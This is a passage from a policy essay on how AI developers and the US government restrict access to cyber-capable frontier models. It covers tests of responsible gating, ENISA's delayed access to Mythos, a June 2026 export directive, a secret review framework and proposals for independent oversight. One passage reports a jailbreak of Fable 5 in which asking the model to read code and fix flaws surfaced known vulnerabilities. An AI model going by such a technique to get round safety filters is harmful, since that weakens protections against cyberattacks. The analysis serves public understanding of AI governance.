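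| Narrow limit | No: Anthropic withheld the whole model | Partly: most sessions ran normally, but filters blocked much security work | Mostly: refusals target attacks but also catch defenders | Mostly: safeguards depend on the approved work |
| Published and equal rules | No | Partly: anyone could buy Fable 5, but AI developers had no route to an exemption | Partly: broad factors and unexplained exceptions | Mostly: detailed proofs, but Glasswing members skipped reapproval |
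| Limits on internal use | No announced limit on research | No: Anthropic kept the use it denied to others | Partly: pauses and monitoring | Partly: pauses and monitoring |
| Conditions stated and kept | Partly: better safeguards, with no set standard | Partly: new safeguards, but less precise than Anthropic had wanted | Partly: Blue customers are still waiting for Astra | Partly: Anthropic opened applications as planned but set no conditions for going further |
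| Some gain given up | Partly: lost sales, credits and a little cash | Partly: less exclusivity, but no loss of research lead | Partly: large credits, but a higher price for GPT-6 Cyber | Partly: credits and no extra charge for Mythos |
| Reasons and outside review | No | No | No: retries only in some cases | No: reapplication after seven days |
| Visible restriction | Mostly: public, but with over 40 unnamed members | No for AI research, yes for the rest | Mostly | Yes |

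### How to weigh a mixed result

Counting how many tests a developer passes would be misleading, because some tests are much easier to pass than others. Suppose 90% of cautious developers and 70% of strategic ones make their restrictions visible, while 30% of cautious developers and 5% of strategic ones limit their own research use. Suppose also that an observer initially considers the two kinds equally likely. A visible restriction raises the chance that the developer is cautious only to 56%, while a hidden one lowers it to 25%. For the internal-use test, passing is stronger evidence than failing, since passing raises the chance to 86% and failing lowers it only to 42%.

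A test result is therefore most informative when a developer fails an easy test or passes a hard one. Under the same assumptions, a developer that makes its restriction visible but doesn't limit its own research has a 49% chance of being cautious rather than strategic, while one that does the reverse has a 67% chance. These percentages are invented, and combining them this way assumes that the test results are independent.

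Failures on these tests often share a cause. Anthropic launched Glasswing in a hurry, before it had good filters or an application process. That could explain why the limit was so broad, why there were no published eligibility rules and why refused organisations had no review. If so, these aren't three separate signs of bad faith. But haste doesn't explain the lack of a limit on internal research, and it becomes a weaker excuse each month. By December both companies had had plenty of time to set up an appeal process.

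It also matters whether the failures share an innocent explanation or mainly benefit the developer. Haste might explain why Anthropic hid Fable 5's limit on AI research, but not why it offered competitors no exemption while its own staff could do the same work. This unequal access is the clearest sign of leverage in the table, although Anthropic's disclosure and quick reversal of the secrecy count in its favour.

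No single test can separate responsible gating from leverage, partly because the tests conflict. When Anthropic made its limit on AI research visible, it had to block more harmless requests, so it did better on visibility and worse on narrowness. Publishing more evidence may expose unpatched flaws, and explaining every refusal may help impostors, so a developer that passed every test completely might be taking too little care.

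A strategic developer could also pass most of the tests if it valued the resulting reputation enough. But some tests are useful whatever the developer's motive. For example, a security firm that is denied access and has nobody to appeal to depends on the developer's goodwill, even if the developer restricted its model purely out of caution.

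## Does it help if a government or an independent body decides?

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. One of his examples is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a cruel order, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has to watch the master's moods and stay in favour. Pettit called this domination. Its opposite, non-domination, means not being subject to another's unchecked power.

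Pettit accepted power that is subject to checks. A judge, for example, has great power over a defendant but has to follow published law, give reasons and accept that a higher court may overturn the verdict. Under his theory, a developer's motive for restricting a model matters less than whether anyone can hold the developer to rules and whether the people who depend on its decisions have any say in them.

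Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* made a similar complaint in April 2026. Anthropic had decided by itself not to release Mythos Preview widely. No regulator could have required that decision, and no government could have stopped a wide release. The essay accepted that Anthropic's choices looked reasonable. Its greater concern was the next company, whose leaders might release the same capabilities to everyone.

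A company's refusal to serve someone creates a serious dependence only if that person badly needs the product and can't get it elsewhere. A restaurant does not dominate the people it turns away, because they can eat somewhere else. Similarly, a programmer who wanted Mythos Preview for ordinary work had other good models available. But a public agency that had to protect hospitals and power grids from attacks that one company's model could reveal was in a weaker position.

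Choosing which governments can use a restricted model involves foreign policy decisions that no company is well placed to make and that Anthropic's staff were not elected to make. Even a simple rule, such as giving credible defenders access first, leaves open who those defenders are. An American company may think of the firms that run systems Americans use, while people in a smaller country may think of their own government's cyber agency. Some governments might also use the model against their own citizens, so the developer would have to judge which ones are democratic enough and revise its list when a friendly government becomes less democratic.

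### ENISA's five months

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months for a Mythos model. The EU asked for access soon after Anthropic's announcement in April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and would then ensure it had access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

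Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model around the end of May. Reports that ENISA already had the model were premature, because the two sides had not settled the terms. It was still unclear how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. A source also told Agence Europe, for *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the European side had to put a secure framework in place first.

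The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. An insider quoted in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* said that AISI, the British testing institute, did not get the newer version either.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. The comparison with Anthropic makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because Astra was a model for the general public, which gave OpenAI less reason to hesitate, and because an American export order held up Anthropic's talks during the summer. Even allowing for this, a public agency responsible for Europe's cyber defence had to wait about two months, from April to early June, for a private company to decide.

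The EU's AI Act became enforceable against the riskiest general-purpose models on 2 August, about five weeks before ENISA got access. The Commission has not said whether its new powers led to that access. Whether they did matters more than the length of the delay. If Anthropic shared the model voluntarily, it can refuse to share the next one, but if ENISA has it because the law entitles European authorities to examine it, the next request should go faster and depend less on Anthropic's opinion of the applicant. ENISA does not have access to Mythos 5.1, which suggests that Europe still depends at least partly on Anthropic's consent.

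A regulator also needs staff to use its legal powers. The Next Web reported that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they want ready by the end of 2026. That would remove one cause of delay on the European side.

### Somebody had to decide

Anthropic's supporters can reply that in April there was no public body to hand the decision to. EU enforcement had not started. California's law on advanced AI and a similar one in New York, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to disclose what their models can do, but neither lets a regulator stop a release. Anthropic had to decide alone whether to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, to selected users or to nobody. If it had waited for a legitimate authority, cyber defenders would have had no access to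 the model.

This is a good defence of Anthropic's decision to act, but a weaker defence of how it acted, and it gets weaker with time. A passer-by may have to take charge after an accident, but should hand over when the ambulance comes and shouldn't resent questions afterwards. Anthropic could have published its criteria or let an outsider hear complaints without a new law.

### June 2026: the government steps in

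The American government was the first public authority to take control. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells officials to create classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners.

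The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. But government departments kept their existing powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export-control law to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To ensure it complied, the company switched off both models for every customer. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised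 companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so the fullest public account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without a jailbreak.

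Anthropic admitted no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It had aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to catch the people who used them. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release hardly any new models. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

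The government had its own reasons. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and basically said "he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (quoted by O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The complaint is fair, because a company that tells officials its model is too dangerous to sell, and two months later sells a filtered model of the same class, should expect them to ask whether the filters work. But Anthropic said the US government had helped test those filters in the weeks before the launch. Officials therefore had a chance to object earlier, and a warning before 9 June would have caused much less disruption than a recall after it.

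The directive also fit the danger poorly because it sorted people by nationality. Its terms barred a French engineer at Anthropic but not an American criminal. Some organisations, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA was shut out. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, observed that access followed the export rule rather than merit.

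On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June the government lifted the remaining restrictions. Fable 5 became available to the public again, but Techzine reported that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

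At the same time, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI agreed and expected wider availability within weeks, but it said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

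### A framework that nobody outside may read

Two people told CNBC that by July the administration had gone further and was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice through their own programmes (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials can decide who gets a model early without formally approving its release.

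On 4 August the White House showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies. It did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, so companies without an invitation did not know what it contained. People briefed on the meetings described some of it for Axios' *Scoop*:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
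- It leaves out open models.
- While the government reviews a model, for up to 30 days, the developer has to limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.
- Officials from several departments carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Critics with very different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, attacked a "de facto licensing regime" that he expected to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had produced. Nolan (2026) reports both objections in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the rulebook to be published (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent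 advantage*).

The administration had not published the framework by 13 October 2026, and apparently still has not. On that date, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. As of December 2026, officials have an acknowledged part in one set of decisions, since they and Anthropic together review applications for the company's narrowest tier. It is unclear how far officials shaped the first customer lists for GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2.

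### Did the leverage disappear or move?

The government can fairly be judged by the same tests as the companies, especially those on published rules, review and equal treatment. It does worse on published rules than Anthropic or OpenAI, which both publish at least broad criteria for trusted partners. The government has a good reason to classify the questions it uses to test models, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them, but it has no comparable reason to hide what makes an organisation a trusted partner.

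Judicial review is more complicated. The executive order creates no rights enforceable in court, but nearly every executive order includes a clause saying so. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the Commerce Department's controls, also exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, though constitutional claims remain possible. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticised Fable 5's hidden limit, argued that the most important legal questions in AI now concerned the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and that the courts would ultimately settle the disputes of June (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

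Courts can restrain a government, as Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon showed, but a security firm that Anthropic rejects would struggle to find a legal claim. The government therefore does slightly better than the developers on this test, although a lawsuit is a slow remedy when a model's lead lasts only a few months.

The record on whether developers are treated evenly is mixed. Given the Pentagon dispute, an observer might suspect that the June directive was another punishment for Anthropic. The limits on OpenAI two weeks later weaken that suspicion but don't eliminate it, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own.

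Some smaller developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, although others thought that models outside the framework would face fewer obstacles. Because the framework excludes open models, it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary review would hardly reach them anyway.

Unlike the companies' own rules, the framework limits staff access during the review, which restricts the internal use that gives a developer a research lead. In the earlier example of a 30% speed-up, a developer would lose about nine days of progress in a month without the model. The effect may be smaller in practice because taking part is voluntary, and officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible, by which time staff may have been using them for months.

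Overall, the intervention moved some of the leverage and removed very little:

| Kind of leverage | Developer's position in April 2026 | After the government stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | It chose its customers and prices | It still sets prices, but officials can influence who gets early access |
| Technical | It could use the model freely for research | Mostly unchanged, apart from limits during a review |
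| Informational | It knew far more about the model than anyone else | It shares more with officials, while the public has to trust both |
| Political | Officials needed its permission to use the model | Officials can delay its products, and foreign governments may need the consent of both |

The NSA has gained the most. Under the order, its director decides which models are covered, and the government can have a model for up to 30 days before any other partner. The NSA defends American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to keep some flaws secret. But the order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. The public can't see how officials weigh fixing flaws against keeping them secret.

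Foreign customers are probably worse off. When only Anthropic was restricting access, ENISA could turn to OpenAI, but that option is worth much less if one government can restrict both companies. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the June directive revived a European debate about an American "kill switch". In Pettit's terms, Americans partly control this new gatekeeper because they can vote their government out. A hospital in Lyon has no vote in Washington and no contract with the White House, so it now faces a second gatekeeper it can't control.

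A second gatekeeper can reduce either wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals, but makes the other more common. Suppose that a developer and a government official each approve 80% of honest applicants and 5% of impostors, and that they judge independently. If applicants need both approvals, only 0.25% of impostors get access, but so do only 64% of honest applicants. If the official instead hears appeals from people the developer has refused, 96% of honest applicants get access, along with almost 10% of impostors. Requiring both approvals makes sense for tools that attack power grids, and Anthropic and the government do require both for those tools. For everyday defensive work, an appeal would help more.

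### An independent industry body

Andy Hall, an academic who has spent eight years advising technology companies, looked for an option between company and government control. In *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, he proposed turning Glasswing into an independent organisation for the whole industry, with its own board and funding. He thought a body limited to cybersecurity would not calm the public's deepest fear, which was about the power of a handful of companies to make decisions that people expected elected governments to make.

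Hall drew on three older organisations. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because a meltdown at one plant would turn the public against them all. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises stockbrokers, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. Underwriters Laboratories is a private company that certifies products as safe. Manufacturers came to need its certificate because building codes, insurers and retailers relied on it.

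From such cases Hall took four conditions for credible self-regulation:

1. Independent experts do the assessing.
2. Staying out is costly.
3. Enough companies take part that outsiders can't profit from the members' restraint.
4. Regulators, insurers or courts stand behind the body's judgments.

AI developers could meet the first condition fairly easily, since AISI and METR already test their models. For the second, Hall suggested that the big cloud companies could refuse to carry models that the body had not certified. For the fourth, he pointed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, has taken more than 120 compliance actions under such an arrangement. This would not need a new law, but the FTC could act only on broken promises, so a developer could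 avoid action by promising little or by withdrawing from the code before doing what it forbids.

Participation is the hardest condition to meet. A nuclear plant can't move abroad and needs a government licence to operate, but Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the downloadable Kimi models, has no reason to join an American industry body. Such a body could still make American companies fairer to their customers, but it could not keep a capability away from attackers once a non-member had published it.

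Hall's examples also address a slightly different problem. INPO judges how utilities run their plants, and Underwriters Laboratories judges products, but neither decides who may buy the electricity or the products. Most of Hall's proposal concerns checking a model before release, using standard tests that developers can prepare for and that give quick results. But a developer's leverage over customers comes mainly from choosing who can use the model, and a body that certified models could leave that choice with the developer. INPO would not be a good model of openness either, since it does not publish its ratings of individual plants.

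FINRA is the most useful of the three. It decides which firms may join, and if it refuses a firm that needs membership to do business, the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. A similar body for AI could set the rules for restricted models, let each developer apply them, and hear complaints from anyone a developer turned away. Companies will sometimes accept binding decisions from outside. Meta's Oversight Board, which Hall helped to design, can overrule Meta on which posts to remove, though it has not persuaded Meta's competitors to join.

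### The risk of a cartel

Hall warned that a badly designed body could become a cartel, with competitors having to ask for licences that Anthropic and other established companies had a reason to withhold. His own suggestion about cloud companies could lead to this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic. If they agreed to carry only certified models and had a say in certification, a new developer would need approval from its rivals' investors to reach most business customers.

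In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law by ordering its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The exchange's role as its members' regulator did not excuse it from treating him fairly. An AI body that gave reasons and heard appeals would therefore be legally safer for its members as well as fairer to applicants.

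A lawsuit in September reminded developers of the legal danger of cooperating. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development and to spend more effort on safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, for a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money, much as rivals who agree to raise prices do.

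The subscribers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts suggesting that the companies agreed to act alike, not just allege that they did act alike. Four executives publicly praised the same idea on one day, but they did not obviously agree to anything, and each could have been commenting on policy. To suggest an agreement, the subscribers cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow"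 down. But those employees were asking the government to support a global effort, and companies and their staff may lawfully make such requests.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Members of an industry body would have to meet, share test results and agree on which capabilities to withhold, and a court might see any of these as an agreement between competitors. Amodei anticipated this problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated such discussions "or at least enable[d]" them. An independent body would therefore probably need some form of government approval, which would give the government some of the power that Hall wanted to place elsewhere.

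### A legal power to pause releases

Just Security's essay proposed giving a regulator the legal power to test a model before general release and pause it if the risk is too high. Congress could give this power to the FTC or a new agency. Developers could train and refine a model without interference until they wanted to release it broadly. The decision to pause would depend on foreseeable harm, and the essay pointed to California's threshold of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. California currently uses that threshold only to require developers to report what they are doing about such risks.

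This would have been better than what happened in June. Officials would have had to examine Fable 5 before its launch, under rules that Anthropic could read. Anthropic had said it would accept such a process. A rule based on harm would also have given no reason to separate users by nationality.

However, a threshold would still leave the regulator with discretion. AISI's tests measured how often Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network, and estimating a number of deaths from that takes a lot of guesswork. The regulator would have to make those guesses, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby it. Published estimates and a right of appeal would therefore matter as much as the threshold.

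The proposal also would not cover the decision that started the argument. Anthropic never planned a general release of Mythos Preview, so a regulator that could act only on general releases would have had nothing to pause, and the company would still have decided alone who could use the model. Changing that would require a law that also covers limited releases. The developer, which can act quickly, could still make the first decision about each applicant, and a public body could hear appeals.

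Any such law has to pass Congress. An executive order would be a shaky basis for mandatory licensing, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise powers of great economic and political importance. Requiring a licence to publish a model might also face a First Amendment challenge, although courts allow some licensing schemes that have clear standards and prompt review.

One proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian control. Its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that the work belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", rather than in the national security establishment. Earlier bills on advanced AI have stalled in committee over party disputes, states' rights and fear of losing to China.
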